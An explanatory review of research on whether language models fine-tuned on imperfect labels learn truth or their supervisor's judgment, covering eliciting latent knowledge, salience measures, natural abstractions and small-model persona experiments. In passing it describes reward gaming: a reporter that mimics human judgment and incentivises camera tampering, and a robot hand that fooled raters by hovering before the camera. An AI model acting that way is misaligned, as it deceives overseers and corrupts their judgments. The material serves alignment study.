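# Salience of truth and of the supervisor's judgment in pretrained language models

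## Two rules that fit the same labels, and what it means for one to be more salient

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. It learns a lot about the world, and about what people believe and how they write, because both kinds of knowledge help it predict text. But a base model mainly continues documents. To get a model that answers questions or grades solutions, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples that each pair an input with the desired output.

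The supervisor is the person or model that provides those outputs, or labels, and the student is the model that learns from them. Supervisors make mistakes, which matter most when developers want help with questions that no human can check. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes, as part of OpenAI's alignment plans, the hope that a large model could learn the concept "truth" from questions people can answer and then apply it to questions they can't. Whether that works depends on which concept the student learns from the labels, because it could learn to predict the supervisor's judgment instead of the truth.

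### The two rules

Suppose a supervisor marks 1,000 statements as true or false. The supervisor is right on 920 of them and shares a popular misconception on each of the other 80. Here are two statements of each kind.

| Statement | Truth rule | Supervisor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain | true | true |
| The Atlantic is larger than the Pacific | false | false |
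| People use only a tenth of their brains | false | true |
| A goldfish forgets everything within seconds | false | true |

A student that has learned the truth rule marks a statement as true if it is true, while a student that has learned the supervisor rule marks it as true if the supervisor would. The two students give the same answers on the 920 statements but different answers on the 80 misconceptions, where the labels always match the supervisor rule.

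Each rule depends on a different feature, meaning something the network computes, and a base model could easily have both. The truth rule needs a truth-tracking feature, which varies with whether a statement is true. The supervisor rule needs a supervisor-predicting feature, which varies with what the supervisor would say about the statement, including any errors.

The standard names for the two rules come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In its example, an AI system controls the locks and traps of a vault that holds a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answers. This training could produce a direct translator, which translates the predictor's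 information about the vault into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

If the labels contain no errors, both reporters get every training question right. The human simulator does so almost by definition, because, as *ELK Proposal*, a later post on the same problem, points out, it reproduces the process that generated the labels. But if a thief feeds the camera a fake picture, the direct translator reports a theft while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Worse, the system chooses its actions by how good the predicted result looks to people, so a human simulator leaves it with an incentive to tamper with the camera.

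That worry arises even with a supervisor who makes no errors. Errors add to it, because the human simulator can copy any systematic error (one that follows a learnable pattern) and so fit the labels better than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues set errors aside for most of their report. They saw many promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors, and thought the deeper obstacle was more likely to be inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. The two problems are hard to separate in a pretrained model, because real labels contain errors and pretraining has already biased the model toward some rules.

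"Truth rule" is a slight simplification, because a direct translator reports what the model has worked out, and the model can be wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between honesty (a model reports what it believes) and truthfulness (what it reports is true). If a base model has learned the goldfish story as fact, its direct translator will repeat it, and the goldfish statement can't be used to tell the rules apart. A fair test needs statements that the model gets right and the supervisor gets wrong.

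### Present is not the same as salient

Salience is how easily prompting, probing or fine-tuning picks up a concept that a model already has. Presence is a weaker property, which requires only that the information is in the model and could be recovered with enough effort.

A linear probe can show that a model's activations encode a concept, but not that the model uses it. Activations are the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, and the probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of them. Researchers train it on activations from labelled statements and then test it on new ones. A high score means that the concept is linearly decodable. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews two standard precautions against reading too much into a probe's success. One is a control task, in which researchers give words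 random labels and check how well a probe can learn them; a probe that learns them well may be memorising words. The other, from Elazar and colleagues, is to find the direction in the activations that encodes a concept, delete it and measure how much the model's performance changes. Neither precaution ranks two concepts that the model does use.

A concept can be present in a model without being salient, as an experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. The experiment used pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and arbitrarily labeled that poem the better one. The paper's method, which looks for a coherent set of labels without seeing any correct ones, did no better than guessing at which poem was labeled better. The model, with 70 billion parameters, could almost certainly detect the word "sun", but the word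 had nothing to do with what the model associates with a good poem. Salience therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a claim that truth is "more salient" than the supervisor's judgment needs to specify the prompt, or at least the range of prompts.

Work on simpler features gives one reason to expect salience to matter for fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes similar results from image experiments, in which Hermann and Lampinen gave networks two features that predicted the labels equally well. The networks typically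 favoured the feature that had been easier to decode linearly before training. In some cases they even relied on a feature that predicted the labels less well, because its relation to the labels was linear and the better feature's was not. A network can therefore learn an accessible rule over one that fits the labels better, which is what would have to happen for a model to learn the truth rule despite the 80 misconceptions. However, none of these features was truth, and the same mechanism would favour the supervisor's judgment if that were more salient.

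### How researchers measure salience

Probe accuracy is the most common measure of salience, and Burns and colleagues suggest it as one possibility. On a group of language tasks, they found that training on correct labels gave an average accuracy of 72% for probes and 82% for fine-tuning the whole model, so a linear probe on the final activations evidently missed some of what the models could do. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, notes that a stronger penalty on a probe's weights biases it towards whatever is salient in the activations. A probe with many labels and a light penalty is closer to a test of whether the information is present at all.

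**Few-shot accuracy** can be measured without training the model. The researcher puts a few worked examples into the prompt, adds a new statement and compares the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false". If five examples are enough for good answers, the concept must already be easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues found that five-example prompts did poorly with most model sizes, but with the largest models they came close to fine-tuning on many tasks.

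The number of labels that fine-tuning needs is the measure closest to the practical question. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned three models on questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B had learned, but the same number brought out most of what Llama 3 70B had learned. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's service accepted. The comparison with the two Llama base models is rough because GPT-4o mini had already received further training after pretraining.

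The most direct way to compare the salience of two concepts is to run a search without labels and see which concept it returns first. The researcher gives a method unlabelled statements, and the method looks for a set of labels that is coherent according to the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using political claims with two uncorrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. They asked for factual correctness in the prompt, but nearly every method returned labels that matched political leaning better. They infer that political leaning is the more salient feature.

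If salience means "what the search finds", it can't also explain why the search found it. Avoiding this circularity requires a second measure of salience that doesn't depend on the search. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) gives an example of such a check for facts about named things. Its main tool reads out what a model's internal state makes available about a subject before anyone has asked a particular question. The paper found that this readout agreed with a test based on plain text generation, in which the model continues phrases such as "is best known for" over 90 tokens and a fact counts as prominent if it appears.

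Different ways of measuring salience don't always agree. Mallen and Belrose got 58% accuracy from few-shot prompts on three tasks where guessing gives 50%, while fine-tuning the same 8-billion-parameter model on about 4,100 correct labels raised accuracy to 87 or 88%. (The prompts used labels from a weaker model, so the two results are not exactly comparable.) Wen and colleagues found a starker difference. When they gave base models a carefully optimised prompt with no labelled examples, accuracy was often no better than chance. Yet on two benchmarks, one on common misconceptions and one on school mathematics, their unlabelled search on the same models matched the results of training on correct labels. Correctness therefore seemed hardly accessible when measured by the prompt, but it was the first rule the search found.

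Some of this disagreement probably reflects how salient the task is, not how salient the concept is. A base model may fail on a bare prompt because nothing in the text indicates what sort of answer should follow. Mallen and Belrose found that adding just two examples to the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to five percentage points at the same cost, and that the quality of the examples' labels hardly mattered. They think the examples make the task more salient. But the measures may also differ in how much they favor truth or the supervisor's judgment. Burns and colleagues suggest that few-shot prompting encourages a model to predict some distribution of human text, whereas fine-tuning encourages it to output what it knows. If so, prompting favors human judgment from the start, and a result from prompting may not hold for fine-tuning.

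Their paper lists "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among its open problems. Later work has added measures without settling on one. Whatever the measure, comparing the salience of truth with that of the supervisor's judgment requires test statements on which the two disagree. A probe that scores 95% on the 920 uncontroversial statements in the example has found truth, the supervisor's opinion, or some blend of the two, and its score would be the same in each case.

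### Salience as a head start

One way to make salience precise is to treat it as a higher prior, where a prior is the probability that a learner gives a hypothesis before it sees the data. EleutherAI uses this idea to explain why some students outperform their weaker supervisors. On its account, the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's imperfect heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. This leaves open how much labeled data it would take to outweigh that prior.

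Suppose that, of the 1,000 statements, the supervisor mislabels the 80 misconceptions and also carelessly ticks the wrong box on 20 others, at random. The truth rule then mispredicts 100 labels, or 10%, and the supervisor rule mispredicts only the 20 careless ones, or 2%. An ideal Bayesian learner that considers just these two rules and knows both error rates updates its odds between them after each label. The natural unit for its evidence is the nat. One nat multiplies the odds by *e* (about 2.72) and equals about 1.44 bits.

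| Kind of label | Share of labels | Probability under truth rule | Probability under supervisor rule | Evidence for supervisor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules predict it | 90% | 0.90 | 0.98 | +0.085 nats |
| Misconception | 8% | 0.10 | 0.98 | +2.28 nats |
| Random slip | 2% | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.61 nats |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the supervisor rule's probability to the truth rule's. Its average, weighted by each row's share, is about 0.23 nats per label in favour of the supervisor rule. The error rates give the same number more directly. For a rule with error rate *p*, the average surprise per label is the entropy, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). This is 0.325 nats for the truth rule and 0.098 for the supervisor rule, a difference of 0.227.

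If the truth rule starts 20 nats ahead, the prior odds in its favor are about 485 million to one. At 0.227 nats per label, that lead is gone after about 88 labels, only about seven of which concern misconceptions. After another 88, the odds are about 485 million to one against the truth rule. To stay ahead through all 1,000 labels, it would have needed to start about 227 nats ahead.

The result depends on how common the systematic errors are. With 10 misconceptions instead of 80, the truth rule's error rate falls to 3%, the supervisor rule gains only 0.037 nats per label, and the same 20-nat head start lasts for about 545 labels. With no misconceptions, the rules make identical predictions and the head start never shrinks, however many slips there are. Christiano and colleagues likewise argue that a training method biased towards the honest reporter on perfect data would still find it on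 slightly imperfect data. They call the amount of imperfection the method can tolerate its "margin of error". They add that the margin grows if the learner needs fewer examples, and that a learner needing only 10,000 can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000.

This describes an idealised learner, and the 20 nats are an invented figure. Fine-tuning changes weights in small steps and doesn't explicitly track the odds between two hypotheses. A real student might follow the truth on chemistry and the supervisor on nutrition, or learn a third rule, such as marking whatever sounds authoritative as true. The developers may also stop the training before the lead is gone.

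The supervisor's judgment may instead be more salient than truth. Burns and colleagues expect that future models, trained on human text and very good at predicting what people will say, will have salient representations of human behaviour, and that this could make a human supervisor's errors easy to imitate. In that case, training would favour the supervisor rule from the start, and every misconception among the labels would add to its advantage.

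## Theoretical arguments for truth and for human judgment as the easier concept

Labels never narrow a learner's options down to a single concept. *Magical Categories*, an essay on why success in training doesn't settle which concept a system has learned, illustrates this with black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images, and every way of sorting all of them into "yes" and "no" is a separate concept. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, but an enormous number are left even after a million labels. How the learner sorts the next image depends on which of these its inductive bias favors.

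The same goes for 1,000 statements marked true or false. Arguments about whether truth or human judgment is easier to learn are about which preference pretraining produces. None is a proof, and some were first made about related questions, such as whether an AI would learn human values.

### Facts that bear on many texts

The more text a piece of knowledge helps to predict, the more useful it is to a base model. The fact that water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain helps with physics textbooks, recipes for cooks in Denver and mountaineers' complaints about half-cooked rice. One supervisor's belief about boiling water helps only with what that person has put online. Suppose knowing the fact saves a tenth of a bit in each of 50,000 documents, and knowing the supervisor's belief saves one bit in each of three. The fact then saves 5,000 bits in total and the belief saves 3. These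 figures are invented, but the fact would still save more even if 5,000 were too high by a factor of a hundred.

That gives the model many separate facts, but not yet a truth feature, which has to work for statements about goldfish as well as boiling water. Collin Burns, first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, has suggested how one could arise. Accurate text tends to stay accurate, so a model that tracks whether the statements so far were true can better predict later ones, much as a model that detects a reviewer's bad mood can better predict the verdict.

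*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) makes a broader version of the case. The post is about human values, so applying it to truth is an extension. It starts with a model that simulates a forest molecule by molecule. Such a model could predict anything about the trees, but no simple quantity inside it would represent "tree", so counting trees would require a complicated translation from molecules. Wentworth calls this translation the embedding. Real neural networks that learn only to predict often have a very simple embedding for "tree", such as one neuron or one direction in the activations.

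His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The presence of a tree matters to someone across the valley, but the exact positions of the molecules in its bark don't, because that information is lost in noise. A network with limited capacity can't pass every molecule's position from one part of a calculation to the next, so it passes the summary. Networks with different architectures and different data have the same limit, so they should end up with many of the same summaries.

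Wentworth estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would have a simple embedding of human values. In later comments he distinguished the things people care about, such as trees and other people, from the values themselves. He was fairly confident that the things are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values, which vary more between cultures. This distinction favors everyday facts, such as whether goldfish forget, because they concern things in the world. But truth as a general property of sentences is a different sort of thing from a tree, and the argument that trees are natural abstractions doesn't directly cover it.

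A comment under *Alignment By Default* adds that naturalness is probably a matter of degree. People can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but it would be very low on the list of things that come to mind. If a stranger points at two power outlets, an onlooker who shares no language with them thinks of power outlets, not of places to keep a screwdriver away from. Naturalness in this sense is the same as salience, and the hope is that a few labelled statements would point at truth in the same way.

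In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), basically rejects natural abstractions and expects AI systems to use concepts alien to people. Wentworth gives that view a weight of perhaps 10 to 20%. In a milder reply, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but expects larger mismatches for concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals, such as "easy to understand", because ease is not a feature of the environment. On this view, it is fairly safe to assume that an AI shares our concept of electrons, but not that it shares our concept of human values.

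### From a learned concept to a training signal

A simple embedding of truth is useful only if fine-tuning picks it up. Wentworth's account of this step is the part of the argument most relevant to labels from an imperfect supervisor. Any data people collect about what they want is a proxy, and a learner with enough clean data will learn that proxy, including how the data were collected. But if the data are so noisy that they fit human values about as well as they fit the collection process, a learner that starts from a pretrained model with a simple embedding of human values can score well by using that embedding. Wentworth describes human values in this case as "a proxy for our proxy".

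This needs labels that are good enough to show that human values are relevant but too poor for the learner to work out how people produced them. Wentworth concedes that this range of quality, or window, may not exist. In the worked example of 1,000 statements, the window would open once the labels had ruled out irrelevant rules, such as marking long sentences as true, and close at around the 88th label, when the supervisor rule had overcome a 20-nat head start.

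He gave the step a 10 to 20% chance of working if the simple embedding exists, and the whole path about a 10% chance. The failure he most expected was that developers would try several training signals and keep the systems that seemed to do what they wanted, which selects for the appearance of doing so. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

Another comment under the post restates the argument in terms of learning theory. Observations are plentiful and labels are rare, so the number of labels a learner needs depends on how complicated the labelling rule is relative to what it has already learned from the observations. A rule that is long when stated in terms of raw text may be short once the learner has the right concepts. Wentworth agreed with this reading. This argument is cleaner than the one about trees, but it also applies to the supervisor's judgment, which could be just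 as short to state in terms of what a pretrained model has learned about people.

### Whether different models converge on the same picture

If natural abstractions exist, models with little in common should organise the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model a set of pictures and the language model the captions. They found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's activations and calculated the fraction that the two models shared. The average of this fraction across items was higher for language models that were better at predicting text.

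They suggest three pressures behind the trend. Fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks prefer simple fits to the data. They also work through an idealised case. The world is a series of discrete events, and each kind of observation (a picture, a sentence) corresponds one-to-one with an event. A certain family of learners, trained to tell which observations occur close together, ends up measuring the similarity of *a* and *b* by

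log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / ( *P*(*a*) *P*(*b*) ) ],

which is how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. A one-to-one observation leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a model of pictures and a model of sentences arrive at the same similarities.

The measured convergence was modest, with scores between language and vision models reaching only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference, and several groups took up the question in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that some similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. They shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to see how high a score chance alone would produce, and rescaled the real scores accordingly. After rescaling, the correlation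 with language ability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They concluded that models come to agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, are more sceptical of the evidence from nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues had used 1,024 pairs, so few that the closest match to a photograph of a car might be the only other car. With 15 million items to choose from, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model could find a car in the same pose, while a language model found a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models of the same kind kept their agreement as the set grew, and image and text models kept theirs when the neighbourhood also grew, to 1% of the items. This suggests that image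 and text models share broad categories but not much detail. Koepke and colleagues also found that the advantage of stronger language models levels off among recent ones.

The latest work finds a bit more agreement between models. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, linked all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap survived the correction for chance and generally grew with the models' capability, so the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The overlap weakened when they also required the links' lengths to match. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the idealised derivation implies that the distances should agree, but the tests haven't found this. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds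 that researchers have no consensus on what the representations are supposed to be converging to.

These tests are decent evidence that models share a coarse map of which things are related, but weak evidence about truth, because none of them compared true statements with false ones. "A goldfish forgets everything within seconds" and "a goldfish can remember things for months" are about the same fish, and any good model would probably represent them similarly. The one-to-one assumption also fails exactly where the two rules disagree. "Goldfish" and "three-second memory" often occur together in text because people repeat the story, although no real event corresponds to it. Two language models trained on that text could converge on the misconception.

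### Truth obeys logic, and few other features do

If a statement is true, its negation is false. A statement's topic needn't change when it is negated, so researchers can look for truth inside a model by searching for a feature that flips under negation, without knowing which statements are true. Contrast-consistent search, an algorithm that Burns and others published in 2022, uses this idea.

For such a search to succeed, the model mustn't have too many features that behave like truth. Burns expects there to be few, because computing whether a claim is true, or whether a person would think so, would often be useful to a very capable model. Computing whether Bill Gates would think so would be of little use unless the prompt had mentioned him. Picking one of *k* candidates takes log₂ *k* bits of information. Burns usually imagines one to three bits, or two to eight candidates, and thinks that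 even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

He also proposes a way to choose between the last two. On questions that the model can answer and no human can, a feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Researchers can check this without knowing the answers.

Both halves of this argument have problems. A supervisor who is sure that goldfish forget everything will also deny that they remember, so the supervisor's judgment passes the negation test about as well as truth does. The confidence test rules out a feature only if that feature reflects the limits of human knowledge. A feature for what a confident crank would say could give a confident answer to every question. Burns himself guessed, at the end of 2022, that the language models of the time might have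 a feature that meant roughly "what a human would say is true" and nothing more. He expected future, superhuman models to have a separate feature for their own view. He also worried that a model might know things without connecting them to language, just as the game-playing program MuZero has superhuman concepts that it has never put into words.

Paul Christiano, in a reply to Burns, thought that their disagreement depended on whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimises the loss". If truth is a linear feature of the activations, then answering honestly is much simpler than almost any way of cheating, and ordinary training with a preference for simple rules would find it too. Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth is simpler, at least for some time past human level. Burns put the chance at 75 to 80%,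 but most of that came from cases in which developers would first have to prompt the model suitably or adjust its training.

### Predicting people who are sometimes wrong

The case for human judgment begins from the same fact about pretraining as the case for truth. Every human-written sentence in the corpus reflects what its author believed or wanted readers to believe. If a forum post opens with "Everyone knows that goldfish", the most likely continuation is the myth about their short memory, and a model that could compute only truth would predict it badly. To predict well, a model has to infer what the author thinks from the website, the spelling and the subject. The persona hypothesis goes further and treats truthfulness as a trait of the speakers that a model has learned to imitate.

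One reader of *Alignment By Default* turned this into an objection. A model that is extremely good at prediction will have concepts of what various groups of people would *say* about values, as well as a concept of human values themselves. If the training data consist of things people said, the concepts of what people would say will match the data better, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one of them is the best match. Wentworth agreed, replying that this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if natural abstractions exist, and that his 10 to 20% estimate came from roughly this consideration.

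The objection largely applies to truth as well. In place of human values and opinions about them, the model has facts and what different groups believe about them, such as pub-quiz regulars, newspaper readers and people who last studied science at school. Suppose the model has concepts for the beliefs of 20 such groups, and each has a 5% chance of fitting a given supervisor's labels better than truth does. If the chances were independent, at least one would fit better with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 concepts, the probability would be 92%. Real groups share most of their beliefs, so the true probability would rise more slowly with the number of concepts.

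Burns's claim that there are a handful of truth-like features is compatible with the reader's objection that there are dozens, because the two counts cover different things. Burns means features that a model computes for almost any statement, whether or not the context calls for them. The objection covers every concept that the model could use if training rewarded it. If fine-tuning starts with the features that are already active, which seems plausible, Burns's short list matters more at first, and the longer list matters more as the number of labels grows.

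Christiano illustrated the underlying contrast in 2015 with two systems that label videos. The first predicts which label a human would give. The second connects videos and descriptions directly, roughly as a human brain does. They agree on ordinary videos but may differ on a video that shows only an offer of $100 to anyone who labels it "apple". The first system reasons about the human, so it may predict that the bribe will work and answer "apple". The second uses human concepts to interpret the video itself, and detects text but no apple.

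Christiano thinks a search for short computer programs would tend to find the system that simulates a person, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the one that reports the truth. A short program can run for a very long time, so "simulate this person and report the answer" takes little space to write down, however much computing it requires. A circuit needs additional parts for every additional step. A language model has a fixed number of layers for each token, so in this respect it is more like a circuit, which favours truth. But pretraining has already made the model build whatever machinery it uses to predict people, and fine-tuning can reuse that machinery, so the advantage for truth is smaller than the limit on layers alone would suggest.

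In 2021, Christiano and colleagues restated the contrast as one between a direct translator and a human simulator. If the model's own concepts are very unlike people's, translating them could take more computation than working out what a person would say. A model might even apply human concepts correctly while having no compact way of translating its internal states into them. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a research proposal based on work with Christiano, aims to avoid relying on which of the two a model learns. It would use machine learning only on questions of the same kind as the training questions, and have people supervise how the model generalises to new kinds.

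### Errors that follow a pattern

Learners can tolerate a lot of error if it is random. Networks trained on handwritten digits still do well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. If the noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two of them on average, so the correct digit gets three of the 21 labels. About 86% of the labels are wrong, but the correct answer is still the most common, and more data makes its lead clearer. Suppose instead that the only errors come from labellers who usually read a seven with a bar through it as a one. Perhaps 1% of all labels are wrong, but the most common label for these sevens is also wrong, and more data increases the network's confidence in it.

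The best-known statement of this worry is item 20 of MIRI's *agi ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts the errors. It isn't obvious how much follows from this. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue, opens with one participant saying they really don't understand the item.

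*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue written as a stage play between the hopeful Simplicia and the despairing Doomimir, led to a longer dispute over the same point. There, the dialogue's author wrote as Simplicia and Wentworth apparently wrote as Doomimir. Doomimir's writer warned that he wouldn't necessarily say all of the character's lines himself, especially the harsh parts.

Simplicia starts from the result about noisy digits. She asks why biased ratings would make a network more than slightly worse if it can learn despite so many bad labels. Doomimir answers with item 20 and with a robot hand trained on people's ratings of videos of it. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only looked as if it were grasping the ball. Simplicia objects that the robot's controller learned from scratch, from the ratings alone. A language model is first trained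 on the internet, and developers then change it only a little, often with a penalty for moving too far from its original predictions. Doomimir thinks that training on the internet will, if anything, make it easier for the model to exploit raters.

Simplicia cites an experiment on summarising text by Stiennon and others. As they relaxed the penalty, the summaries got ever better scores from the reward model, a network that stood in for the human raters. Actual people liked the summaries more at first and then less and less. Simplicia takes this as a sign that staying close to the pretrained model does some good, which seems right. But the result has little bearing on item 20, because that dispute is about people's systematic errors. Here the summaries scored well because of mistakes in the reward model, and people noticed the problem.

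Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on the supervisor's errors being "compactly describable", as the example of 1,000 statements with 80 misconceptions and 20 random slips shows. Each rule can be judged by how much information it takes to state and how much surprise remains in the labels once the rule is known. Listing 80 arbitrary exceptions among 1,000 statements takes about 276 nats, because there are so many ways to choose them. If the exceptions are popular misconceptions, and the model already has a concept of popular belief, a rule that includes them might take only about 20 nats more to state than the truth rule.

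| Rule | Extra information needed to state it | Surprise over 1,000 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 nats | 325 nats | 325 nats |
| Truth, with an arbitrary list of 80 exceptions | 276 nats | 98 nats | 374 nats |
| Popular belief | 20 nats | 98 nats | 118 nats |

An ideal learner prefers the lowest total, so it would treat 80 unconnected mistakes as noise and stay with the truth, but it would switch to popular belief if the mistakes were ones that everybody makes. The first case partly vindicates Simplicia, since an error can be perfectly repeatable and still not be worth learning. Because the supervisor is wrong equally often in both cases, its error rate isn't enough to predict which rule the learner will choose.

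### The unfamiliar supervisor, and how much truth goes into predicting one

One reply to the case for human judgment is that the particular supervisor isn't in the corpus. Someone hired next month to label statements may have written almost nothing online, so the model would have to learn a concept of that person's opinions from the labels, whereas it already uses a concept of truth.

That reply works well for quirks but poorly for common mistakes, which a model can learn to predict from other people's writing without any data on this supervisor. Suppose the supervisor holds only some of the usual misconceptions, so that popular belief misses 40 of the 80 errors and wrongly predicts an error on 20 other statements. Together with the 20 slips, popular belief then gets about 8% of the labels wrong, and its total rises to about 299 nats. That is still slightly lower than the total for truth,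 but a somewhat worse fit would reverse the order. Burns and colleagues call the general concern "imitation saliency", and how strongly it applies presumably depends on how typical the supervisor's errors are.

A different reply is that even if the model predicts the supervisor, it needs the truth to do so. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* compares this to predicting students' errors on a mathematics problem, where it helps to know the correct answer. If a supervisor is right about 920 statements out of 1,000, the natural way to predict their judgment of a statement is to work out whether it is true and then whether people tend to get it wrong. The model would then use the truth to predict the supervisor's judgment, so the truth would presumably be no harder to find than the judgment.

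This argument is more convincing for some statements than for others. Nobody has written down an opinion on whether 4,817 times 263 is 1,266,871, so a model has to do the multiplication, or something like it, to predict what a careful person would say. But thousands of people have written about goldfish, and a model can retrieve the usual opinion without using what it has learned about fish to work out whether that opinion is true. Even when a model does work out the truth in order to predict the supervisor's answer, this only makes the truth available for it to report. Fine-tuning rewards matching the labels, so the model can still give the supervisor's answer.

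### Available concepts and the order in which a student finds them

Together, the two sets of arguments strongly suggest that a capable base model would have both concepts. Knowing the facts helps it predict a great deal of text, and so does knowing what people believe about them. Christiano, Burns and Wentworth disagree about how likely a model is to have both concepts, but all three consider it possible.

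The arguments give conditions under which a student should learn truth or the supervisor's judgment first, rather than a general answer. Truth should do best when there are few labels, the supervisor's mistakes have no common theme, and people haven't already answered the questions in print. A large number of widely shared misconceptions should favour the supervisor's judgment. Between these extremes, the result depends on how large an advantage pretraining gives truth. An advantage of 20 nats would produce a very different student from an advantage of 200, and no one has derived the figure from first principles.

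## Small models trained from scratch: when a truth feature forms

A truth-tracking feature seems to come from pretraining. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes probes of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, that perfectly separated true from false statements about animals. When the model's weights were replaced with random numbers, the same kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.50 is guessing. But this doesn't show which property of the training text produced the feature. That is hard to find out from a web-sized corpus, because nobody has a list of its true sentences, and they also differ from the false ones in style, topic and frequency.

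Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the corpus themselves and training a small model on it from scratch. They then know which statements are true, and they control how common errors are and whether they follow a pattern.

### Learning who is speaking

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) trains a small network on 10,000 articles from an encyclopedia in which no statement is truer than any other. The encyclopedia has three equally common kinds of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, but does not identify the author. A linear classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's activations at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. The network learned to track the author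 because an author's first few propositions help predict the rest.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that a truth feature could form in much the same way. No source on the internet is right about everything, but some are reliable on many subjects and may share other traits, such as a formal style. A model could group these speakers into one truthful persona, infer from the context whether the current speaker belongs to it, and continue the text accordingly. On this hypothesis, a truth feature forms only if truthful speakers have something in common.

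To test that condition, they generated a corpus of arithmetic equations, each labelled with a speaker. Every operator had two possible meanings, and they chose one at random as the true one. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a truthful speaker would apply it to 3 and 2 and get 5, while an untruthful speaker would get 1. They then trained a four-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on two versions of the corpus. In one, two speakers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other, each of the four speakers was truthful about a different set of operators, so a speaker's truthfulness on one operator did little to predict their truthfulness on another.

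The researchers then trained a probe on half of the operators to predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be true. They tested the probe on the other half. The probe did better with the truthful persona, whether the corpus had 8 operators or 20. Without the persona, its scores varied widely from run to run.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the model would extend a speaker's habits to an operator it had never seen that speaker use. When the corpus included a truthful persona, the model favoured the true meaning for a speaker who had been truthful about three other operators, and the false meaning for one who had been wrong about all three. Without a truthful persona, it mostly favoured the false meaning even for the most truthful new speaker. They think this is because the most similar speaker in the training data happened to be wrong about that operator. The model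 had seen the true meaning of every operator, but nothing linked these meanings to one another.

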